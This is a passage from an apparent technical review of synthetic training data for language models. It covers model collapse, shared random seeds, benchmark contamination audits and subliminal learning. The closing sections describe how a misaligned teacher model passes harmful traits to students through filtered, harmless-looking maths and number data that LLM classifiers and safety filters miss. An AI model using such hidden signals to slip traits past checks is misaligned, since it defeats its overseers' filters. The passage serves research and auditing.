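Errors also accumulate over a trajectory. Suppose a small generator gets each step right 90% of the time and a large one 98% of the time, and the small one costs a tenth as much per attempt. Over eight steps, the small generator completes 43% of tasks without an error and the large one 85%, so the small one is still about five times cheaper per correct example. Over 30 steps, the rates fall to 4% and 55%, and the large generator becomes cheaper.

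The case for variety is more likely to apply to agent data, but tool calls have to follow a strict format, and an agent that invents new argument names is wrong. The variety therefore needs to be in the tasks, the customers' behavior and the order of actions. Mixing in ordinary text may also help preserve general abilities, but the right proportion could differ because developers usually teach tool use after pre-training.

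### Training on model output again and again

All the students so far learned from a fixed set of generators. If each student instead becomes the teacher of the next, small losses of quality and of rare cases can build up into model collapse.

A simple case shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the delay before customers return a kettle follows a normal distribution with variance σ₀². The first model calculates the average and variance of *n* real delays, then generates *n* new ones from the normal distribution with those values. The next model does the same using only the generated delays, and so on.

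In any generation, let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the distribution that produced the delays *x₁*, …, *xₙ*, and let *m* be their average. Then

Σ(*xᵢ* − *m*)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − μ)² − *n*(*m* − μ)²

The first sum on the right has an expected value of *n*σ². The average of *n* values has variance σ²/*n*, so the last term has an expected value of σ². The whole expression therefore averages (*n* − 1)σ². Dividing by *n* gives the expected variance of the next model:

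E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/*n*) σ²ₜ

After *t* generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* times the original. Variance is lost because the sample mean is at the center of the sample, so the delays are closer to it than to the true mean. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead would keep the expected variance constant, but in most sequences of models the variance would still collapse toward zero, offset by a few in which it grew very large.

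Larger datasets slow this loss, but low-temperature sampling separately reduces variance. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. For a normal distribution, this multiplies the variance by *T*, so the expected factor per generation becomes *T*(1 − 1/*n*). The table shows the average share of the original variance left after ten generations.

| Examples per generation | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.8 |
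|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.4% | 9.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 10.7% |

Faster generation can therefore protect rare cases if developers use the speed to produce more examples, but it can't make up for sampling that favors typical ones. A filter that selects for typical examples would have a similar effect to that kind of sampling. The exact numbers don't transfer to LLMs, where temperature acts on each token instead of on the whole text.

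The experiment in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) fits this account. It compared a fixed 5,000 synthetic clinical texts per generation with a set that grew to 25,000 by the fourth generation, and the larger sets gave only minimal protection. The formula predicts a loss of less than 0.1% over four generations with 5,000 examples, so the main problem was probably not too few examples, and generating more could not have solved it.

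### Does keeping real data prevent collapse?

The best-known experiments on collapse are by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly retrained language models on the models' own output. The models were repeating phrases within ten generations, according to Liu and Han's *Break Step* (2026), and *Technohybridism* (2026) describes how rare cases in the original data disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't normally discard their old data. In their work, errors stayed bounded when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it. The kettle example shows why. If each model learns from all the delays so far, the second batch makes up half the data, the third batch a third, and so on. Each new batch moves the average by less than the one before, and the expected share of variance lost over all generations is at most

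(1/*n*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64/*n*

With 100 examples per batch, the models would lose no more than 1.7% of the variance on average, however long the process continued. If each batch replaced the last, they would lose 63% in 100 generations.

Dohmatob and colleagues then argued that a bounded error can still be a serious problem. They describe "strong model collapse", in which even a small fixed share of synthetic data stops a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues put the smallest harmful share at 1%, citing a test with a small GPT-2 model trained on children's stories, while *Context Collapse* (2026) puts it at 0.1%.

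The cause is a systematic error in the teacher, which more data can't average out. Suppose a teacher always underestimates the cost of a repair by €10. If it supplies half the examples, a student that fits all of them equally well will underestimate by €5, whether it sees a thousand examples or a billion. If the teacher supplies 1%, the student will underestimate by 10 cents.

Li and Zou (2026) prove this kind of limit in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* for models that predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With a synthetic share of *p*, the remaining squared error is proportional to *p*² times the squared difference between the teacher and the truth. This error never reaches zero, but at *p* = 1% it is only a ten-thousandth of the teacher's own error. Strong collapse can therefore occur but be too small to notice until a dataset is very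 large.

Training on synthetic data first and real data afterward can remove the limit. Li and Zou show that a student trained in this order can keep improving as the amount of real data grows, because the later training corrects the teacher's bias. Agent pipelines often put synthetic trajectories near the end of training instead. The proof covers only linear models, so it doesn't establish that ending with synthetic data harms an LLM, but it gives developers who have real conversations a reason to test using them in a final stage.

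Evidence from actual language models is mixed for a single round of training. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with mixtures of rewritten and natural text at foreseeable scales, but mixtures that contained textbook-style text written from scratch gave notably higher loss in some subject areas, especially with small amounts of data. Niklaus and colleagues saw a similar difference. Cosmopedia scored 10.33 on its own, well below most of the rewritten datasets. Agent trajectories are closer to text written from scratch than to rewritten text, because the generator supplies most of their content.

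### When every request uses the same random numbers

Liu and Han found that some rapid collapse comes from a server setting that uses the same random seed for every request. They had small models continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, trained a fresh copy of each model on half of the results, and repeated the process. With a shared seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences in a StableLM model's output fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. With a separate seed for each request, it stayed above 99%.

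The model server vLLM picks each token by drawing a random number *q*, usually a small one, for every possible token and choosing the token with the highest ratio of probability to *q*. Over many separate draws, each token appears with exactly its intended probability. But when all requests in a batch have the same seed, they get the same *q* values at the same positions. A token with a probability of 10% and a *q* of 0.05 is chosen 64% of the time on average, so it can appear at the same position in many unrelated texts.

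Training on those texts makes the lucky tokens more probable. If the next generation reuses the seed, the same tokens get the same advantage again and are selected by a larger margin. Liu and Han tested the two conditions separately on the StableLM model.

| Seed setting | Distinct four-word sequences at the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all requests, reused every generation | 98.1% | 15.2% |
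| One seed for all requests, changed every generation | 98.1% | 95.5% |
| One seed per request, reused every generation | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| One seed per request, changed every generation | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The severe loss occurred only when requests shared a seed and that seed was reused. In longer runs with two other models, one phrase still spread to 15% of texts and another to 30% when the shared seed was changed. The damage also remained in the model. After three generations with the reused seed, the phrase that had appeared in every text still opened 46% of texts when each request had its own seed.

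Sharing a seed across requests affects even a dataset that a developer generates only once. In five of the models, before any retraining, 6% to 9% of texts began with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% when every request had its own seed. A developer who sets a single seed to make a run reproducible might unintentionally make the data more repetitive. Deriving each request's seed from the run, the generation and the request number avoids this without reducing speed.

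The effect did not appear in the two models that Liu and Han tested at a temperature of 0.7, and all their models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters. They found signs of shared seeds in data from an earlier study of model collapse, where three-quarters of the rows in one round were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. They can't tell how much this affected that study's conclusions, and they did not check whether other reports of rapid collapse have the same cause.

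Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations, while the other five drifted slowly, as the theory predicts. One of the three, from IBM's Granite family, produced long runs of symbols in 93% of its texts. Almost all of its four-word sequences were still distinct, so a developer who measured only the share of distinct sequences would have judged the dataset very diverse.

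## Corpus audits: benchmark content in synthetic data

The training experiments judged datasets mainly by their students' benchmark scores. Those scores are misleading if the data contain the benchmark's own questions, because a student can do well by having seen the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and removing such material decontamination.

### How test questions get into generated data

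The most direct route is to use benchmark questions as seeds, as Matrix did in two of its speed tests.

Seed documents can also contain test questions, because people post exams and solutions online. Pipelines that select for reasoning content are more likely to keep these pages. Matrix's web pipeline kept about 5% of 25 million pages, so if every page with an exam question passed, filtering would make the share of such pages about 20 times as large. Any rewording by the pipeline then makes the test questions harder to recognize.

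A generator may also reproduce test questions from its own training data. *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents 9,225 problems that GPT-5 wrote from topic names alone, such as "Additive combinatorics". No benchmark question served as a seed, but a model asked for a hard problem with one checkable answer may write one that was in its training data.

Finally, a prompt can imitate a benchmark's format without copying any of its questions. For example, FinePhrase's table prompt resembles WikiTableQuestions, one of the benchmarks Niklaus and colleagues used to test their student models.

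The table shows which checks would probably work for each route.

| Route | Would comparing the wording find it? | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question used as a seed | Usually, if the row repeats the question | Record the seed of every row |
| Seed document contains the question | Before rewriting, but often not afterward | Search the source documents |
| Generator remembers the question | Only if it repeats the question closely | Compare finished rows by meaning |
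| Prompt imitates the benchmark | No | Test the student on a different benchmark of the same skill |

### Benchmark seeds in Matrix

Wang and colleagues name MMLU-Pro and Tau2-bench as sources of tasks for trajectories that developers can use for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. This made sense for a speed test because the older programs already ran on the same tasks. They trained no student model on the output, so the choice did not inflate any score in their paper. If someone later trains a model on data made this way, its scores on these benchmarks could be inflated.

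MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions with up to ten answer options each. If the million-dialogue run drew evenly on all the questions, it produced about 83 dialogues for each. The older program's 300,000 dialogues would have given about 25 for each.

Filtering could make the contamination worse. About 48% of the dialogues, or roughly 40 per question on average, ended in agreement on the official answer, and a developer would naturally keep those. But filtering with the benchmark's answer key passes that key into the training data. Even random guessing among ten options would have a 93% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 25 attempts, and a 99.98% chance in 83. Generating more dialogues per question therefore leaves fewer questions without one that reveals the answer.

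MMLU-Pro would no longer be a fair test for a student model trained on these dialogues. Scores on the older MMLU would also be suspect, because MMLU-Pro reuses many MMLU questions. Benchmarks of programming or competition mathematics would mostly remain usable.

All 22,800 Tau2-bench conversations come from the benchmark's telecom domain. The standard version of that domain has 114 tasks, which would mean exactly 200 conversations per task. Training a student model on these conversations would mean training it on the telecom test itself. Its scores on the retail and airline tasks would be less affected because those tasks use different tools and company policies, although the training would still have exposed it to the general format.

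### Searching by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the Olmo 3 model, which its developers publish, for semantic duplicates of test questions. They call the presence of such duplicates in training data soft contamination.

The search covered a random 1% of the pre-training data and all data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight H100 GPUs. For each test question, the researchers took the 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets whose embeddings were most similar to the question's. They gave a Gemini model either the 100 closest of these texts or a random 100. The model judged whether learning to solve the training problem would be enough to solve the test problem, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the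 pairs it accepted.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate among its closest matches. The share was 75.9% for programming contest problems from CodeForces, and easier contest problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

Some of the matches are clearly the same task. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and the search found a few lines of Python that do this under a comment in Chinese. Another asks for the volume of a sphere, and the match is a short C function for the same calculation. (The C version gives the wrong volume, because it divides 4 by 3 as whole numbers and gets 1.)

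Other matches are duplicates only in a loose sense. One exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its match is to find the largest sum of any contiguous run of numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but a programmer would have to notice the connection. Pairs like this, with different problems but the same algorithm, made up 63% of the classified duplicates for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP.

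Spiesberger and colleagues labeled 190 pairs by hand to validate the Gemini judge. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates in any category. The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds.

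This conclusion is less secure for the share of problems with *at least one* duplicate, because small error rates add up over many pairs. The judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false duplicate 99% of the time. The second check should remove many of these, but the paper gives no error rate for it. Checking only the closest match gives stronger evidence, because there are far fewer chances for a false positive. This found a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems but only 28.4% of CodeForces problems.

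The search also found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score and has since fixed the error. That score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles probably caused the rise. However, it had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so an increase of this size can occur without contamination.

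### Why standard filters miss these duplicates

The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. The table gives the share that each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Matching 13-word sequences (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
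| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These methods look for shared wording, so they were unlikely to match a Chinese comment with an English exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published procedures for nine models and found that every method described in detail compares wording. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions comparing meaning, and it doesn't explain how.

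Audits that compare wording have found much less contamination. Niklaus and colleagues flagged any document that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark example. Their rewritten text had 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the educational web pages it came from. The worst combination of prompt and generator had 5,991 flagged documents out of about 10.5 million, or 0.057%. They conclude that the contamination is negligible.

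The drop from 841 to 735 is weak evidence that rewriting removes test content. Rewriting changes the wording, so the rate could fall even if every test question remained. The rate also varied by generator, ranging from 633 for Falcon 3 to 858 for Llama 3.2, slightly above the 841 for the source pages. DCLM, the baseline web collection, had a rate of 365.

Still, copied wording doesn't seem to explain which datasets produced good student models. REWIRE had the highest rate, about 1,900, but its student scored slightly below DCLM's.

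Zhu and colleagues found almost no wording shared between their problems and the questions in GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of expert-level questions. For each pair of problem and test question, they divided the number of eight-word sequences found in both by the number found in either. They then took the highest result for each problem and averaged these over the dataset. The average was zero for GPQA-Diamond and 0.0000079 for Humanity's Last Exam. A single exact copy among the 9,225 problems would have raised the average by about 0.00011, so the audit rules out exact copies of those questions. They did not compare meaning, and they left out the AIME and HMMT mathematics contests, on which they also report results.

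The dates of those contests allow a partial check for memorization. Zhu and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, which can't have memorized the HMMT contest of November 2025 or AIME 2026. Their main student model scored 9.7 and 1.9 points higher on these two contests than its starting model. On three earlier contests, the changes were 5.3, −0.3 and 6.5 points. Memorized contest questions therefore don't seem to be the main source of the gains. But the contests are short, and the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7-point gain runs from 1.5 to 18.9.

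Low contamination in one audit and complete coverage in another can both be correct, because the audits define a match differently and count different things. Niklaus and colleagues report the share of *documents* that match a test question, while Spiesberger and colleagues report the share of *test questions* that match a document. If a dataset of ten million documents contained one duplicate of each of the 257 MBPP test problems, every problem would have a match, but only about 0.003% of the documents would.

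Neither result gives the rate for data written by agents. Spiesberger and colleagues note that Olmo's pre-training data contain relatively few rephrased texts, and they expect more duplicates in private datasets whose developers rephrase text on a large scale.

### What happens as datasets grow

Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. At that rate, a million examples would contain about 400 duplicates of each problem. A faster pipeline would produce more duplicates without changing their share of the data.

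If the examples are independent, the chance that *N* of them include at least one duplicate of a particular problem is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, where *r* is the rate of duplicates. This rate is very uncertain. The researchers sampled texts from the 0.1% closest to an MBPP problem and found that about 40% were duplicates of it, which gives a rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000. They searched about 350 million texts, so this rate implies around 140,000 duplicates per problem, yet they report finding only tens to a hundred. Because they checked only hundreds of texts per problem, the low count neither disproves nor confirms the rate.

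The table gives the chance that a particular problem is covered, using the estimated rate and a much lower rate of 100 duplicates in 350 million texts.

| Examples in the dataset | 4 in 10,000 | 100 in 350 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 25% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 94% |

Even at the lower rate, ten million examples would cover most of the benchmark. Real generators repeat themselves, so they would probably duplicate common exercises many times and unusual ones rarely or never. A more diverse dataset could therefore contain duplicates of more test questions.

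### How much duplicates raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates using 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. They found no natural duplicates of these in Olmo's data, so they could control how many a student was trained on. They made duplicates by writing new stories from the logic behind 125 of the mysteries, sometimes changing details that didn't affect the solution.

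Each student was a base model trained on 10,000 examples. In the contaminated version, 500 of these were duplicates, four for each of 125 of the 250 mysteries. A third version used exact copies instead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ten passes through the data. "Seen" mysteries are the 125 with duplicates or copies in the training data, and "unseen" ones are the other 125.

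| Student | Mysteries | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The result for Olmo is the least secure, because its two versions were indistinguishable on these mysteries after five passes, and the later gap came partly from a decline in the clean version.

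Spiesberger and colleagues describe four duplicates per 10,000 examples as a natural rate, but they took that rate from MBPP and found no duplicates for MuSR. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. That would be a surprising share of ordinary web text, but a pipeline whose prompts ask for murder mysteries could easily reach it.

The gain on unseen mysteries also suggests that students learned how to solve this kind of puzzle, not just the answers to particular ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the mysteries with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves. Training on the most similar texts in Olmo's data barely helped, but those texts did not include MuSR-like problems. A better comparison would use new murder mysteries that duplicate no test item.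 If training on those helped just as much, practice with the task would explain the gain.

The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization: a student improves on other questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is mixed. Scores on another detective benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo scored close to chance on it, so it was a poor test of improvement. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates gave little or no benefit, and one version lowered scores by more than 8 points. Duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores by 7.2 points on unseen MBPP problems and by 11.7 points on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. These gains look more like an improvement in programming ability than an effect of leaked answers.

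### Isolating leaked answers

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) separates leaked answers from practice by using answers that skill cannproduce. Each task contains a database query or a short Python program with one missing value, such as a threshold, and lists four options. A private register links a code in the task to the correct option. A model that has not seen the register can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

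For each of two models and two kinds of task, Singh trained a pair of adapters (small sets of added parameters), one on the register entries for half the tasks and the other on those for the other half. This allowed Singh to compare accuracy on the same task with and without the leaked answer, so differences in task difficulty could not explain the result.

Leaked answers can raise scores even when the wording of the question changes. Seeing the benchmark entry raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 to 10.3 points when the task was paraphrased and 2.8 to 5.6 points when its database or programming interface was also redesigned.

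The size of the effect doesn't carry over directly to real datasets. Each register entry appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats, but accuracy reached only 28% to 36%. The 83 dialogues per MMLU-Pro question in Matrix would be a similar number of exposures, but a student model could also work out many of those answers from general knowledge.

### When the judge is related to the generator

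Test results can be biased toward a student model even if none of the questions leaked into its training data. Preference leakage occurs when the LLM judging a student is the same as, or closely related to, the model that generated the student's training data. The student picks up the generator's style, and the judge may prefer that style. If one GPT model wrote Maria's conversations and another graded the student's replies, the grade might partly measure how much the student resembled GPT. Benchmarks with fixed answers, such as AIME, largely avoid this problem.

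A comparison by Zhu and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to rule out such favoritism, although its judges evaluated problems rather than students. The judges ranked the three problems in each set, one each from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, giving three points to the best and one to the worst.

| Judge | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 1.14 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
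| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

OpenAI's judge preferred GPT-5's problems to Gemini's by 0.47 points, and Google's judge preferred them by 0.35, so any favoritism toward a judge's own company was small. But o4-mini had also helped select the GPT-5 problems for the dataset, which may have raised their scores. Both judges usually ranked the human-written problem last. If LLMs share a preference for LLM-written text, using a judge from another company would not reveal it, and the comparison included no human ratings.

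### Contamination or legitimate practice?

Developers may want some of the gains that come from similar training data. If a shop needs an assistant to handle returns, it makes sense to train it on thousands of conversations about returns, and better performance on new returns is a real improvement. On this view, developers should try to cover every common task in training, and a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks matters less.

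Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this objection is valid, but reply that developers should then state openly that their test tasks are not separate from their training tasks. They also argue that even very thorough coverage of known tasks may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

Much of this disagreement is about what a score should show. The MuSR students got better at new mysteries of the same type, so their scores fairly measure that skill. But the scores are poor evidence of better reasoning in general, and they don't allow a fair comparison with a model that had no such practice. The practice argument doesn't apply to *LeakScale*, where knowing one register entry doesn't help with any other task. Matrix's dialogues would combine both effects, because the student would see official answers and practice reasoning through exam questions.

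### Removing test content and designing better tests

Comparing wording is still useful because it takes little computation and can catch exact copies, such as those from ZebraLogic. Synthetic data pipelines can also record the seed of each row, while the source of text collected from the web is much harder to reconstruct. Developers can then remove every row that started from a benchmark question, however much the agents changed its wording. Reserving half of a benchmark for testing is less reliable, since training on one half of MuSR also raised scores on the other.

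Finding duplicates by meaning takes more work. Comparing a million rows with the 257 MBPP test problems produces 257 million pairs. If embeddings first select the closest 0.1% of rows for each problem, a judge checks only 257,000 pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a small, openly available model for judging these pairs and trained two early versions. On pairs labeled by their larger judge, the two versions found 89% of the MBPP duplicates and 84% of the CodeForces duplicates. At least 97% of the pairs the versions flagged were duplicates according to the same labels.

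Removing everything such a filter finds could damage the dataset. If 4 in 10,000 examples duplicated each of 257 problems, and no example matched more than one problem, duplicates would make up about 10% of the data. Many would be basic exercises that a student programmer needs. For a benchmark as simple as MBPP, it may be better to keep the data and stop using the benchmark to measure performance on unfamiliar problems.

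A generator can't have memorized new test questions, such as those from recent mathematics contests, but training on similar questions can still give a model an advantage. To detect that advantage, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a second benchmark that tests the same skill and on which the model already scores well above chance. If only the first score rises, the gain is probably narrow.

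## Teacher-student experiments: hidden traits and poisoned content

To study subliminal learning, researchers give a teacher model a known trait, have it write data about something else, and test whether a student model trained on that data acquires the trait.

### A teacher that prefers owls

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described a student model that came to prefer owls after training only on numbers. *Nature* published the full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

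The researchers create the teacher by instructing or training a copy of a model to love owls. The teacher then writes sequences of numbers. A filter keeps only sequences in a strict number format, so none can contain any mention of owls. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences and ask it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the study, reports that in experiments with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. Traits also passed through code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

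Harmful traits passed in the same way. After training on insecure code, one teacher had become misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. The researchers kept only its mathematical solutions that were correct and looked harmless, but a student trained on them still became misaligned. In a pipeline, these solutions would have passed both a correctness filter and a safety filter.

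Cloud and colleagues also looked for traces of the traits in the data. LLM classifiers did not reliably detect them, and neither did a model shown many of the examples in its prompt. The researchers found no traces when they read examples themselves.

The effect depended on the student model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Traits can also pass between models with different names. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

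### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher. A simplified version of the argument fits in a few lines.

Suppose the student still has the shared starting parameters and the teacher's parameters differ from them by a small amount Δ. For a given prompt, let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

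η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about.

A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's liking for owls by matching its score for a number. Both parameters start at 0 in the teacher and the student. The liking for owls is *a*, and the number's score is 3*a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 0.1, which also raises the score to 0.3. A student trained to match only this score adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the score, ending at *a* = 0.09 and *b* = 0.03. Its score is then 0.3, and it has 90% of the teacher's liking for owls.

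In an unrelated model, the same score might be −3*a* + *b*. Training this student to match 0.3 would then give *a* = −0.09, lowering its preference for owls. Without a shared starting point, learning to match the teacher's numbers need not give the student the same preference.

The proof covers one small training step, while real students take many steps on sampled text. Cloud and colleagues therefore also tested a small image classifier. The student learned to recognize handwritten digits without training on any images of digits or on the teacher's scores for the ten digit classes.

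### A single direction inside the model

In June 2026, two groups published explanations of what happens during longer training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to one direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations by roughly the same amount in the same direction on every prompt. Researchers call such a shift a steering vector because adding it to an ordinary model's activations steers its behavior.

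During training, the student's activations moved in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students hardly acquired the trait. When they added it to a teacher that had no instruction about cats, students acquired the trait. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. The researchers tested 16 animals on a Qwen model. Steering had no effect on its preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them either. Across all 16 animals, the correlation between the strength of steering and the strength of transfer was 0.75. A direction from one model was a poor fit for another model's numbers, which would explain why traits rarely transfer between unrelated models. Blank and colleagues don't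 claim that the steering vector accounts for the whole effect.

### How fragile is the effect?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Its rank setting limits how complex a change the added parameters can make. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, peaking at 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

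How strongly the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student was trained, with Qwen's standard system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tested the student only with an empty prompt could easily have missed the trait.

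In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer under much broader conditions. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers released versions with different starting parameters and training data. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the target animal, and by how much its probability exceeded that of its matched control in those runs.

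| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

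Traits can therefore pass between different models, but the effect is usually far weaker. The medians leave out runs with no clear effect, so the typical gain between different models is even smaller. In Pythia, the strongest of these gains often required long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

The same experiments show that the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Replacing the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so their order seems to matter more in some models than in others.

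Transfer between different models was more common in on-policy distillation, where the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs. But much of this signal was less hidden, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which were higher for animal names. In a related test with two sizes of Pythia, removing those names from training eliminated almost all transfer from the smaller model to the larger one. Pipelines that save only finished text don't pass on these probabilities.

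### Where the studies conflict

| | Models | Training all parameters | Plain gradient descent | Unrelated teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Chat models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | No transfer | No transfer | Compared directions only, with a poor match |
| Nief and colleagues | Chat models, mainly 4 to 7 billion | No transfer | Transfer at a suitable learning rate | Not tested |
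| Tang, Anand and Paulo | Base models, mostly 160 million to 1 billion | Transfer | Transfer | Weak transfer |

The results on training all parameters are compatible if read narrowly. Transfer vanished in several chat models in the June papers, while the later paper shows that it can survive in a small base model. The measurements also differ. Tang, Anand and Paulo measured the probability of an animal's name, which can rise before the student's answers visibly change. Blank and colleagues found that training all parameters still moved activations in the teacher's direction, though less consistently, so the effect may often be present but too weak to see.

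Studies disagree about whether transfer occurs under plain gradient descent, a training method that uses the same step size for every parameter. Blank and colleagues found no transfer and could not reproduce another group's positive result. Every group found transfer with adaptive methods such as Adam, which most developers use, so the disagreement matters more for theory than for data pipelines.

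LoRA matters more in practice because many smaller developers use it to adapt existing models, though large developers often train all parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the strong GPT-4.1 results come from LoRA or from training all parameters.

### Students that acquire a related trait

Most of these experiments test students only for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested for 30 traits at a time, such as 30 colors or 30 cities. They used five open models and gave each student the same base model as its teacher. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the probability of some other trait rose by a larger factor than that of the teacher's trait.

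The other trait was often closely related to the teacher's. A teacher with a preference for emerald could give its student a preference for green. When one teacher preferred vermilion, its student ended up only about 17% more likely than a control student to answer "vermilion", but the student's probability of answering "red" grew more than 50,000-fold from a tiny starting value. The pattern also appeared when the teachers wrote mathematical solutions or Python code.

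A developer who knows that a teacher has one bad habit should therefore also test the student for similar habits. If the teacher recommends one courier too often, the student might instead favor express delivery in general. No experiment has tested that example, and colors may be more closely connected inside a model than business habits are.

### Social bias in harmless-looking text

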